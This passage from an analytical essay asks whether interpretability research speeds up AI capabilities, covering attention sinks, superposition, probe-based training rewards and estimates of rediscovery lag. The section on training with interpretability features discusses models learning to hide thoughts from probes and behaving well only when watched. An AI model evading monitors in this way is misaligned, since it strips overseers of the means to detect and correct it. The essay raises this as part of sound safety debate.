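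*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) measured attention in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on Wikipedia text and found that the heads do use the learned term. In the twelve layers that can attend to the whole text, the term received 34 per cent of the attention. The first token still received 9 to 17 per cent in six of those layers, but its values there were at least as strong as a typical token's, so the heads were apparently using it as content.

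The Chinese company MiniMax tried the same term and rejected it. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token still acted as a sink in several heads, and that the change wasn't worth the extra parameters and complexity. MiniMax identified these sinks from the attention weights, but the gpt-oss-20b measurements suggest that weights alone don't show whether a head is using the first token as a sink or actually reading it. The term may therefore have worked better than MiniMax thought.

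Large models also use Qwen's gate, according to second-hand evidence. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) say in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* that Alibaba adopted it in Qwen3-Next, which appeared about four months after the gating paper. Rizwan and colleagues say that Moonshot AI's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 uses it in the 24 of its 93 layers that attend to the whole text.

So research into the internals of transformers has changed, and perhaps improved, models that people use. The link is strongest for gpt-oss, because its learned term makes sense only as a response to sinks. A commenter quoted earlier doubted in 2024 that interpretability had made any major counterfactual contribution to capabilities. The research on sinks doesn't clearly refute that, since nobody has published what gpt-oss would have scored without the term, and if any one group had not supplied the idea, others would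 have.

OpenAI's release came about two years after Miller's post, and Qwen3-Next came about two years after Qualcomm's gate. OpenAI may have used the term earlier in models whose designs it keeps secret, so it took at most about two years to adopt it. Alibaba moved much faster once its own team had the result. A similar finding published by a safety researcher outside the labs may therefore take years to have any effect, unless a lab team repeats the experiment at a scale it trusts.

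### What causes sinks, three years later

Labs started using these fixes without an agreed explanation of what they were fixing. The 2026 papers still give conflicting explanations, and they differ on whether a sink is a fault.

Sun and colleagues at New York University trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, changing one thing at a time. In the standard model, 46.0 per cent of attention heads had a strong sink. Adding a gate that depends on the current token cut this to 4.5 per cent but barely changed perplexity, from 10.1 to 10.0. Adding a rescaling step at the end of each block removed most of the massive activations but left the sinks almost unchanged. They concluded that sinks and massive activations can be separated, and that sinks are a makeshift gate that a model learns to do without when it has a real one.

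The length of the texts mattered even more. When Sun and colleagues trained a model only on its predictions beyond the first 2,048 tokens, strong sinks fell to 1.2 per cent of heads. They think heads use sinks to ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. Rizwan and colleagues found a compatible result in models with about a million parameters. Models trained to predict every token put 31.6 per cent of their attention on the first one, while models trained only to answer a question at the end put 4.9 per cent there. In both experiments, sinks became rare when fewer of the training predictions left a head with nothing useful to look up.

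How sinks form varies between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that three parts of GPT-2 together produce its sink, and that disrupting any of them weakened, moved or removed it. Newer models don't all have these parts, so the paper warns that a fix for one architecture may fail in another. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) rejects in its title some researchers' view that sinks are caused by RoPE, the rotation that most current models use to encode position. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) found a characteristic change in the activations of Qwen2.5 and other models two or three layers before a sink appears, and showed that editing this change could strengthen or weaken later sinks.

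Shi and colleagues argue against removing sinks entirely. They masked a few of the dimensions that feed the massive activation in Qwen3-4B, which weakened the sink without eliminating it. Without further training, the model gained 0.1 to 0.9 points on five benchmarks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims to prove that some tasks require sinks.

These results conflict with the success of gates less than they appear to. A model trained with ordinary softmax depends on its sink, as StreamingLLM showed by dropping the first tokens from the cache, but a model trained with a gate from the start never develops that dependence. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* gives another reason not to expect much from editing finished models. It found that removing a sink among the image tokens of models that read both images and text mostly moved the attention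 to the sink in the text and hardly changed the answers.

It is unknown whether the gate still works at a million tokens. Qiu and colleagues tested it only up to 128,000. Kimi K3 accepts a million, but its developers published benchmark scores for that length without measurements of attention. Rizwan and colleagues tried to investigate the question with their tiny models, but couldn't distinguish the gate's effect from noise. First-token attention fell from 31.6 to 26.1 per cent with the gate, while separate training runs of the ungated model ranged from 8.9 to 45.5 per cent. Their gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686, probably because training was so short. The experiment is better evidence that such ideas are hard to test with little compute than it is evidence about Kimi K3.

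### Retrieval heads and the wider catalogue

Attention sinks are only one case, which is too little to support a large conclusion, so it helps to look at other attempts to make models cheaper to run by studying their internals. A closely related case is retrieval heads, the attention heads that find and copy a particular fact from far back in a long text. If only these heads use distant tokens, the other heads can keep a short, fixed-size cache. For example, if a quarter of the heads are retrieval heads and the rest store just 256 tokens each, the KV cache for a 100,000-token text shrinks to about a quarter of its full size.

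Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, list several papers that compress the cache this way. Their survey covers more than 200 papers that use interpretability to improve models, and its section on efficiency contains four other groups of methods:

- fine-tuning only the parts of a model that matter for a task, in one case 0.01 per cent of the parameters
- measuring internal changes during training to decide when to stop
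- skipping layers, or discarding tokens, that contribute little to the output
- storing sensitive layers with more bits than robust ones

The evidence for cache compression and layer skipping consists of experiments in papers, and there is no equivalent of OpenAI's statement about gpt-oss. Companies may still use both techniques, since these change how a company runs a model and don't have to appear in any public description of it.

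The survey also defines interpretability broadly. Many of its efficiency methods rely on what it calls magnitude analysis, which scores each component by a number such as the size of its activations and keeps the high scorers. An engineer who wanted a cheaper model could easily think of that without any interest in how the model works. Zhang and colleagues warn that methods that trace causes in more detail require prohibitive computation above 100 billion parameters.

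Safety researchers do appear in one part of the catalogue, on training. Neel Nanda's analysis of modular arithmetic, mentioned earlier as work that seemed too specialised to matter, produced a measure that shows a network forming a general solution while its ordinary test score is still flat. Jesse Hoogland, who runs the safety research group Timaeus, and his colleagues developed another measure, which marks the stages of a language model's learning, including the formation of induction heads. Zhang and colleagues present both as ways to avoid wasting computation. The spillover heuristic against studying training dynamics would have ruled out both projects. However, their evidence comes from small models, and it is unclear whether either measure has saved a lab any money.

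### Problems that many people run into

Attention sinks were easy to find because they interfered with other work. Anyone who quantized a large model ran into the outliers, and anyone who trimmed the cache carelessly saw the model break down. People with different goals therefore had a practical reason to look inside the network for the cause. For findings of this kind, λ is high and does not depend on safety researchers.

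We can't infer from the history of attention sinks how long people would take to find an inefficiency that causes no such trouble. Any history of this sort has the same limit, because it includes only insights that people have already found, and those are disproportionately the easy ones to find.

The fixes for sinks are also modest improvements to a standard transformer. Hobbhahn and Chan worried that a breakthrough on superposition might cut the necessary computation to a tenth. A result that large would probably require the kind of understanding that researchers still lack even for sinks, where they developed the gate before the theory, which is still incomplete.

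## Insights that safety researchers might bring first

Unlike attention sinks, some inefficiencies may cause no trouble for anyone, so a safety researcher who found one could be years ahead of the labs. How much this matters depends on which kinds of work the labs neglect and how much the neglected insights are worth.

### Slow work with few rivals

Labs favour research that produces useful results soon, so someone who spends three years working out how a network stores its knowledge may have little competition. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues say that architectures now improve largely through trial and error. They argue that interpretability could link particular design choices to their effects, so engineers would have fewer plausible designs to test. If they are right, the first group to do this well could have a real lead.

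But labs may neglect this work because it rarely produces useful results. The sceptic who commented on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* thought that mechanistic understanding had historically underperformed as a research strategy, though this might change once the understanding was good enough. In that case, the neglected insights have a low *g* as well as a low λ. An insight with a low λ can still bring a milestone forward by more than one with a much higher *g*. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, an insight that saves only 3 per cent of the computation, and that nobody else ever finds, brings a milestone forward by four days. The 30 per cent saving in the worked case, with an average lag of one year and a milestone three years away, brings it forward by 2.4 days.

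Safety researchers can also no longer assume that only they have the patience for slow work. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire describes a long research programme for controlling what a model learns from each training example, and admits that the hardest problems remain unsolved. Investors are funding this work. In an online discussion in early 2026, one commenter still couldn't see where investors expected more than $1.2 billion of future profits to come from, if not from helping labs train frontier models. Others doubted that this was the plan.

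### Understanding good enough for alignment

In a short opinion included in Hobbhahn and Chan's 2023 post, another researcher, who signed as Lucius, argued that the level of understanding needed for safety would very likely help capabilities too. He guessed that people would have to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C, without automatic training, that performed about as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Anyone who could do that would know what each part of the network was for, and therefore which parts were wasteful. Lucius expected a lot of waste, since people had found current architectures mostly by guesswork and he saw little sign that these designs were close to the limit of what the hardware and data allow.

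A commenter elsewhere made the same argument by analogy. Quantum mechanics doesn't have separate branches for building bombs and building reactors, and the commenter doubted that the theory of neural networks would have separate branches for making AI powerful and aiming it. Some insights might help one purpose more than the other, but people would often find out which only years after publication.

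Stephen Casper, another contributor to the 2023 post, pointed out that a network usually gets worse at its task when researchers change it to make it easier to understand, for example by compressing it or dividing it into modules. This is a good reply to the idea that interpretable networks are automatically better, but it doesn't answer Lucius. He was talking about what engineers could do with what they learn from a network, including building one that is nothing like it.

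The better reply is that Lucius's argument has little bearing on the findings of the next year or two, since he thought the field had barely begun to understand what happens inside networks. Long before anyone can write GPT-2 by hand, partial successes should show the labs that this research is worthwhile, and they would put more people on it. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* describes a scenario in which an interpretability team publishes a result that could improve models, and the rest of the field, which had considered interpretability an academic curiosity, rushes in and finds many valuable results. The post adds that even this might speed up capabilities less than it seems to, because it is hard to tell what would have happened otherwise.

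In the model, the rush would raise λ for every later interpretability finding. The safety team would have little effect through those later findings, but it would be responsible for starting the rush earlier. The earlier start could matter much more than the gain from the team's original result.

There is also some consolation if Lucius is right. Hobbhahn and Chan thought a world where models are more efficient and easier to understand might be better than one where the same capabilities come from scale and trial and error. But they expected this benefit to shrink as engineers modified the new designs by trial and error and made them harder to understand again.

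### A harmless record

Interpretability has done little for capabilities so far, with local mixing as the most serious exception. Hobbhahn and Chan warned against taking much comfort from such a record, because they expected a few findings to matter far more than the rest. On their view, a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about what a major one would do.

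A run of harmless findings is weak evidence that a field is harmless, as some invented numbers show. Suppose one finding in a hundred brings a milestone forward by 300 days and the other ninety-nine have no effect. The average finding then brings the milestone forward by three days, which is a lot for one paper. But a field that publishes fifty findings still has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no effect. Someone who initially thought such a field was as likely as a completely harmless one should, after fifty harmless findings, still give it a probability of 38 per cent.

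The same reasoning applies to the benefits. Interpretability's weak record of helping alignment doesn't show that it won't help later, as Hobbhahn and Chan noted, so the heavy tail alone is not an argument for caution.

Interpretability also may not advance through rare breakthroughs. 1a3orn, the writer who imagined tools bringing capabilities forward by six months, compared it to cars and open-source software, which improved through thousands of small changes by people who used them. If that comparison is right, a rare insight that greatly advances capabilities is less likely, and a harmless record is stronger evidence that future work will also be harmless.

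In the model, the time an insight saves depends on the logarithm of *g*, which is another reason to worry less about the size of the largest insights. An insight that cuts the necessary computation to a tenth saves at most 310 days, about six times as much as one that cuts it by 30 per cent. Cutting it to a hundredth saves at most twice as much as that. Differences in λ can matter more. The tenfold insight brings forward a milestone three years away by about 15 days if others would take one year on average to find it, and by 147 days if they would take four.

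### Ideas that are public but untested

A safety researcher can cause spillover without discovering anything new, by explaining why a published idea works. Baichuan learned why local mixing helps from research on induction heads, three years after Google had published the idea. In such cases, the relevant delay is how long it would have taken somebody else to give the labs a good enough reason to try the idea.

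Labs need good reasons to test an idea because informative tests take a lot of compute. A typical academic experiment trains a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Allen-Zhu found that at this scale nearly all differences between carefully tuned architectures can disappear, including most of the benefit of Canon layers. The differences became measurable at one to two trillion tokens. An academic with limited compute may therefore test a good idea properly and still wrongly conclude that it has no effect.

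Larger tests cost much more. Each of Allen-Zhu's runs with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens took about 40,000 GPU hours, or roughly $100,000. Comparing transformers with and without Canon layers at that size took four runs, because he trained each design at two learning rates. Google's Primer search tried about 25,000 designs, and training each one once at Allen-Zhu's largest scale would cost about $2.5 billion.

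So even a rich lab has to choose which ideas to test. A commenter on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* said that when an idea doesn't yet have strong results, the choice is highly contingent on what appeals to the research leaders and whether a good researcher is excited about the idea and free to work on it. A clear explanation can help persuade the leaders and interest a researcher, so a safety researcher who explains an old trick could determine whether a lab tests it this year or never.

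However, if a lab has the resources for only ten large tests a year, testing one idea because of an explanation means leaving another untested. The lab gains only if the explained idea is better than the one it displaced, and a persuasive but mistaken explanation would slow the lab down. The spillover from an explanation is therefore smaller than the full value of the idea, unless the lab runs more tests in response.

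Labs can also screen many published ideas more cheaply, without waiting for anyone to explain them, by testing small models on artificial tasks. Allen-Zhu's tasks had already revealed the benefit of Canon layers in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, at between a hundredth and a thousandth of the cost per run. Somebody has to decide which skills the tests should measure, and Fu and colleagues based their choice on research on induction heads. But Allen-Zhu designed his tasks without looking inside trained models, so safety researchers aren't the only source of good tests either.

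### Influence that no citation shows

Explanations might also improve capability researchers' thinking in general, as an admirer of Chris Olah claimed in a comment on plex's post. A sceptic said the most important intuitions came from elsewhere but couldn't go into much detail, so outsiders can't check this.

In another online discussion, one person said that someone trying to build very powerful AI as fast as possible would do a fair amount of interpretability and want to hire Olah. University courses often use his articles, and people who study language models borrow ideas from interpretability research on vision, such as simple detectors that feed into detectors for more complex concepts. A second person thought that courses choose his articles because they are interesting and well presented, and that good engineers would sooner recommend advice about debugging and software libraries.

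The two commenters discussed betting on whether a survey of good machine learning engineers would place any of Olah's interpretability pieces among the ten most recommended readings. The second commenter thought the odds were about four to one against. The first would only bet at two to one in their own favour, because the top ten is a high bar. These odds imply a probability of about 20 per cent for the second commenter and between a third and a half for the first, so they disagreed less than their arguments suggest. The bet also wouldn't measure how much faster anyone worked after reading the pieces.

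Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 study of how other researchers use interpretability papers. The study found that the influence is mostly conceptual, and in most citations researchers don't credit the papers with any change to training, architecture or evaluation. Both sides can claim this as support, since Olah's admirers describe conceptual influence and a sceptic would expect such influence to leave few traces in actual models.

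The sceptic also argued that labs aren't funding interpretability for its hidden benefits to capabilities. Work with large but diffuse benefits is hard to reward, so organisations that follow incentives tend to neglect it, and people often do it because they love it. But if interpretability does have those hidden benefits, the same argument implies that labs would have been slow to produce them on their own. Someone replied that successful companies such as Amazon often have leaders who invest in projects that take years to produce returns. The sceptic answered that hardly any company has such good judgement about everything it does.

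Diffuse influence doesn't fit the formula well, because it speeds up later research instead of adding one gain to *g*. If it made all progress 1 per cent faster, a milestone three years away would arrive about 11 days earlier. No single rediscovery would cancel that effect, but other teachers might. One commenter pointed out that a public Stanford course explains backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network, much as Olah does. Nobody has a good way to tell whether the true speed-up is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

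### A full account of superposition

Superposition is the insight that people most worry safety researchers might reach first. A layer that holds 4,000 numbers per token can represent 4,000 concepts without overlap by giving each concept a direction at right angles to all the others. In superposition, the directions are only roughly at right angles, so the layer can represent many more concepts, but they interfere with each other somewhat.

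The smallest example fits three concepts into two numbers. Each concept is an arrow from the centre of a circle, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If a concept is present, the network adds its arrow to the layer. To check for a concept, the network multiplies each of the layer's two numbers by the matching number in that concept's arrow, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. If only the first concept is present, the three totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, as they should. If the first two are present, the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network detects the right concepts, but at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works well only when few concepts are present at once.

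If we fully understood superposition, we would know which concepts a real network stores, in which directions, and how it calculates with them despite the interference. A safety researcher could then look for concepts related to deception without guessing where they are. An engineer might design a network that arranges its concepts better, or one that calculates only with the concepts that are present. Hobbhahn and Chan's tenfold saving was an illustration of what such a breakthrough might do, and nobody has a real estimate.

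They also thought a method that only extracts concepts from a trained network was less likely to help capabilities than a fundamental insight that would let researchers decode the concepts in any transformer. Experience with sparse autoencoders, which extract concepts, fits this so far. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

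Many people work on superposition. Several groups came up with sparse autoencoders at about the same time, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT and Harvard. Goodfire wants to go beyond existing methods, which look for concepts along straight lines, because networks also seem to arrange information in curved shapes. It is also trying to break a network's weights into meaningful parts. An individual researcher who avoids working on superposition would probably delay a solution very little.

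But most of these people are interpretability researchers, many of them motivated by safety. Superposition doesn't crash training runs or ruin quantization in any obvious way, so capabilities teams have less reason to study it than they had to study attention sinks. If every safety-motivated researcher stopped, the delay could be long. Of the three candidates considered here, superposition seems to have the largest difference between the effect of one researcher stopping and the effect of the whole community stopping. In 2023, Neel Nanda considered it one of the field's biggest open problems and thought solving it was well worth the spillover.

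### Optimisation inside networks

A network trained by optimisation may itself optimise, comparing possible outputs or plans against some goal as it runs. Safety researchers want to find any such process because its goal might differ from the one the developers intended. An engineer who found it could try to run it for more steps, or build it into the design so that training doesn't have to discover it.

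Academics have already found and used simple capability insights from interpretability. Orgad and colleagues mention research suggesting that transformers run an internal optimiser when they learn from examples in a prompt. Another group built on this idea to work out which examples help a model and which harm it. Choosing examples this way can improve results without changing the model, but the gain is small.

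Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, have attracted more attention. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Peking University, Tsinghua University and Nanyang Technological University, covers this research. One study suggests that a model already has the activation directions that produce backtracking, where it abandons an approach and tries another, before it is trained to reason. Reasoning training would then mostly teach the model when to use them. In another study, a very small add-on to each layer was enough to make an ordinary model reason.

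If someone had understood this in 2021, the labs might have had reasoning models years earlier. They instead got there by rewarding models for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, and the models learned to reflect and backtrack in their written reasoning. The survey also cites evidence that reasoning models improve by writing longer texts rather than by computing more deeply for each token. Much of the useful search therefore seems to take place in text that anyone can read, so locating search in the activations would now help capabilities less.

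Many academic groups study reasoning models, so they are likely to quickly rediscover findings about useful kinds of internal search. Fewer people outside safety have a reason to look for an optimiser with a hidden goal. Safety researchers care most about finding such optimisers, and fortunately this seems less useful for making models more capable.

### Internal features as training signals

Developers can easily reward a model for correct code or arithmetic, because a program can check the answer. Checking a long answer about history is much harder, because someone has to identify every factual claim and look it up. Using a stronger AI model with web search to do this is expensive. But a model's activations often contain information about whether a claim is true, even when its answers about the claim are unreliable. A probe that reads this information could supply the reward cheaply.

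*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment behind Goodfire's hallucination probe. The experiment used the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the claims in Gemma's answers and searched the web to check which were false. The researchers then trained one probe to find claims in Gemma's activations and another to predict which were false.

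When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to decide in a separate conversation whether to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes, trained to imitate Gemini's grades, scored the retractions and corrections. Gemma also judged whether each response was readable and relevant, and the reward was the product of these scores. During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations.

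The complete system reduced false claims by 58 per cent. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 13 came from successful retractions and corrections, and 35 from inserting these into the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which apparently made the model more careful. The monitor also helped the original model. With inserted corrections but no training, its false claims fell by about as much as the trained model's did without insertion, which was 31 per cent.

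Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, so the method didn't make Gemma more capable in general. The larger gain was in cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini as the judge. This saving can't be converted into a value of *g*, because it covers only the cost of judging answers for one skill, and training the probes still requires an expensive judge.

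The comparison with Gemma's own judgement may matter more to a capabilities team. When the researchers generated 256 responses to each false claim, using the probes to choose the best one worked nearly 15 percentage points better than using Gemma's written grades. Gemma's activations therefore contained useful information that didn't come through in its written grades. This looks like a real, though narrow, example of the "unhobblings" that plex expected interpretability to reveal. Gemini graded both the training data and the final results, so systematic errors in its grading could affect both, although the researchers also checked examples by hand.

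Goodfire has a more ambitious plan for using features in training. Its essay describes a model that trains on arithmetic written in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training teaches both the arithmetic and the style. Goodfire breaks each update into parts with readable labels, so that it can keep the arithmetic and discard the style. It expects this to let models learn much more from each example. So far, the techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours, and the company says ordinary methods, such as rewriting the training data, can also solve the pirate problem.

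### The dispute over training on features

Some safety researchers think nobody should train models on interpretability. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, an online discussion from February 2026, the opening post calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique". If developers punish a model whenever a probe detects a bad thought, the model may learn to have the same thought in a form the probe can't detect. Breaking updates into labelled parts might avoid this, but one participant replied that the pressure would move to the parts nobody understands. Another thought some versions could be good for safety, because human compassion seems to work in a similar way. People feel compassion when they just believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system apparently responds to internal beliefs. This mechanism usually keeps working as people age.

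Goodfire's experiment partly answers the critics. The probes still worked on the new model's activations after training, and Prasad and colleagues conclude that it was easier for the model to correct false claims than to evade the probe. They acknowledge that more training could change this. Goodfire also suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and keeping another for testing, but says that such solutions need extensive testing before being used in a frontier training run.

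Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He thinks developers will need every available tool for specifying good behaviour, and that internals may reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being watched. He worries more about methods that keep retraining the probe as the model changes, since these could eventually produce thoughts that no probe can read. He also doubts that interpretability is good enough at testing models yet for its loss to matter much.

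The discussion under his post contains some of the most direct evidence about whether labs would do this anyway. Nanda guessed that a lab could rediscover all of Goodfire's work in this area for less than $25 million, and probably much less. The hard parts would be fitting the method into the lab's software and finding a recipe for its particular model, which an outside company can't do for it. He also pointed out that reward models, which developers have long used to score outputs, are often little more than a probe on a language model's last layer. Moving the probe to an earlier layer doesn't seem like a large step.

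Others are already doing similar work. Nanda says that he, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme and the research organisation FAR have worked on using models' internals in training. Goodfire drew on four existing methods, and Hu and colleagues cite academics who want to improve reinforcement learning with measurements of a model's activations. In April 2026 Goodfire published a related method that uses probes to trace undesirable behaviour to the training data. With this many groups involved, we shouldn't expect the basic technique to take long to rediscover.

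Adoption is less certain. Nanda would be very surprised to see frontier developers train on internals in the near future, because changing their highly optimised software would be a huge nuisance and they would do it only if they expected a major gain. One commenter disagreed, saying that adding a probe's score to the reward would take them at most a few days. Nanda agreed that this version would be easier, but still expected labs to resist the extra complexity. If he is right, the labs already know enough to try the technique and are waiting for someone to show that it is worth the trouble. Safety researchers could then bring its use forward by much more than the rediscovery lag suggests if they demonstrated it convincingly.

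The same discussion gives safety researchers a reason to work on the method anyway. Another commenter expected labs to adopt any useful method of this kind unless somebody had already shown that it teaches models to hide bad behaviour. Nanda replied that a junior researcher could show this easily enough, but that critics would also need to show that the method doesn't do what it is meant to do or that it breaks a tool people rely on. A capabilities team has little reason to run those experiments.

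## How to estimate the rediscovery lag

Nobody can observe how long the labs would have taken to find an insight without the researcher who published it, because her paper changes what everyone else does next. We have to infer the rediscovery lag from evidence such as how often scientists make the same discovery independently, when different groups published the same idea, how quickly developers catch up with each other, and whom researchers credit. All of this evidence is biased, and not always in the same direction.

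### Lists of multiple discoveries

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents on the telephone at almost the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 such cases. Many people have taken such lists as evidence that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, proposing in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science* that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, and that those made only once need a special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries were unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

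But Ogburn and Thomas collected only cases with at least two discoverers, so their list of 150 doesn't show what share of all discoveries were made more than once. Merton also pointed out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that we usually know who made a discovery, but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. We therefore don't know how many people have to try before somebody is likely to succeed within a given time.

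The psychologist Dean Simonton found that chance explains both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's rather well. In each, the number of discoverers per case closely follows a Poisson distribution (*Select Publication Abstracts*), which describes how often an event happens if it occurs at random at a constant average rate. The model assumes the same about λ.

Suppose each possible discovery has one discoverer on average. Under a Poisson distribution, 37 per cent of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37 per cent have exactly one, and 26 per cent have two or more. Only the last group would appear on a list of multiples, so the list could be very long even though more than a third of the possible discoveries were never made. Simonton likewise concluded that a large proportion of potential discoveries fail completely. But he also thought the lists might greatly undercount multiples, especially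 those with few discoverers, which would make rediscovery look less common than it is.

### Counting all the discoveries

To estimate a rate, we also need to count the discoveries that nobody else made. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) comes close to this for structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each structure to a shared database before publication. The database hides the structure until its release, usually two to six months later. If two teams upload the same structure before either is released, neither can have copied the other's entry.

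Hill and Stein found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of the 67,297 projects in the sample. Between submission and publication, a team had about a 3 per cent chance of a rival publishing first.

New Things Under the Sun's review *How common is independent discovery?* reports similar or lower figures for other fields. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. If those projects were half finished on average, the risk was about 2.5 per cent per project. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first affected about 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

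The review then covers how likely somebody else would be to make a discovery eventually if the original discoverer gave up. If the chance is 2 to 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody does so within twenty years. That chance seems too high for the protein data, because Hill and Stein's 3 per cent applies only to the few months between upload and release. If that period is four months, 3 per cent corresponds to about 9 per cent a year and an average lag of eleven years. If it is two or six months, the average lag is about six or seventeen years.

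Six to seventeen years is much longer than most people in the spillover debate seem to assume, but it is an average over important and trivial projects. The most popular group of similar proteins in the database has almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. New Things Under the Sun therefore also uses a 10 per cent yearly chance for important discoveries, which leaves only a 12 per cent chance that nobody makes the discovery in twenty years. According to the review, delays should be longest for ideas that turn out to be important but didn't look important beforehand. An odd pattern in a network's activations could easily be one of these, whereas a substitute for attention that needs less compute would obviously be valuable.

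It is unclear whether the protein figures overstate or understate how readily machine learning researchers would rediscover a result. Structural biologists know which protein they want to solve, and there is one right answer. An interpretability researcher may first have to notice that there is a question, which should make rediscovery slower. But thousands of people can test an idea about neural networks within days, and Hill and Stein's main count includes only teams that had almost finished, so it leaves out rivals who were a year behind but would have succeeded.

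The study also found that researchers overestimate the risk of being scooped. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely a rival was to beat them into print between submission and publication. Their average answer was 27 per cent, nine times the observed figure. A safety researcher who overestimated λ by the same factor would believe the average lag was one year when it was nine. In the earlier worked case, where an insight saves 30 per cent of the computation and the milestone is three years away, she would expect to bring the milestone forward by 2.4 days instead of about 34. Researchers who worry about being scooped may therefore be too easily reassured that their work doesn't make a difference.

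### Rediscovery when news doesn't travel

People seldom look for something they know somebody has already found, which limits every record of rediscovery. We learn more from periods when scientists could not hear about each other's work. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The review describes a study of article titles which found that scientists on the two sides worked on increasingly different topics as the war went on, rather than simply making the same discoveries in parallel.

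The Cold War separated American and Soviet mathematicians for much longer. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When contact improved, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems like it. This shows that a large community of very able people can miss something for decades. But a journalist quoted Diaconis because the contact had been so useful to him, and nobody would have interviewed a mathematician who learned nothing new.

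### Estimating a rate from local mixing

Machine learning has no database like the one for proteins, but we can try to estimate a rate from dated cases. The best-documented case is local token mixing, in which each token gets direct access to the tokens just before it. Google published its version, Primer, in September 2021, and seven more versions had appeared by May 2025. The table shows how much the estimate depends on what we count.

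| What counts as a rediscovery after Primer | Number | Years | Rate per year | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every later version | 7 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 6 months |
| Versions that were or may have been independent | 3 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 15 months |
| Clearly independent versions | 1 | 3.7 | 0.27 | 3.7 years |
| Use in very large open models | 1 | over 4 | under 0.25 | over 4 years |

The first row is misleading because several versions came from the same research on induction heads. Removing the versions that clearly depended on that research leaves Anthropic's smeared keys and two doubtful cases, RWKV's token shift and Meta's Canon layers. If the doubtful cases are also removed, the average lag is seven times as long as in the first row.

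The last row counts use instead of publication. Two very large open models, Inkling and Marin, added local mixing more than four years after Primer. Both did so after Meta's results came out, so they count as one event here. Use matters more for the formula because a rediscovery cancels an early gain only if leading developers act on it. Merton similarly argued that repeated discoveries are less wasteful than they look, because scientists often overlook the first announcement of an idea and each further one gives them another chance to notice it. However, some of the four years is adoption lag, which would have delayed a safety researcher's version too, so we shouldn't count all of it as time she could have saved the labs.

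Chance adds a lot more uncertainty. With only one clearly independent rediscovery in 3.7 years, a 90 per cent confidence interval for the average lag runs from nine months to about seventy years. Local mixing is also a biased choice of case, since people know about it partly because so many groups found it.

The gap between two discoveries, which was six months for Primer and smeared keys, is very weak evidence about the true lag. Suppose everyone hears about a published idea within a year and then stops looking for it. If the true average lag is one year, 63 per cent of ideas get a second discoverer in time, after an average gap of five months. If the true average lag is four years, only 22 per cent do, but the average gap is still less than six months. To tell the two situations apart, we also need to count the ideas nobody rediscovered.

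Attention sinks show the same danger. Within about three months of Qualcomm's paper, two more groups independently reported roughly the same insight. That is a rate of eight reports per year, or an average lag of six weeks. We shouldn't expect the same rate for other insights, because sinks disrupted several kinds of engineering work at about the same time.

### How quickly developers catch up

The gap between leading models and their imitators seems to offer much better data, because organisations measure it regularly. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch had earlier estimated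 the gap at three months.

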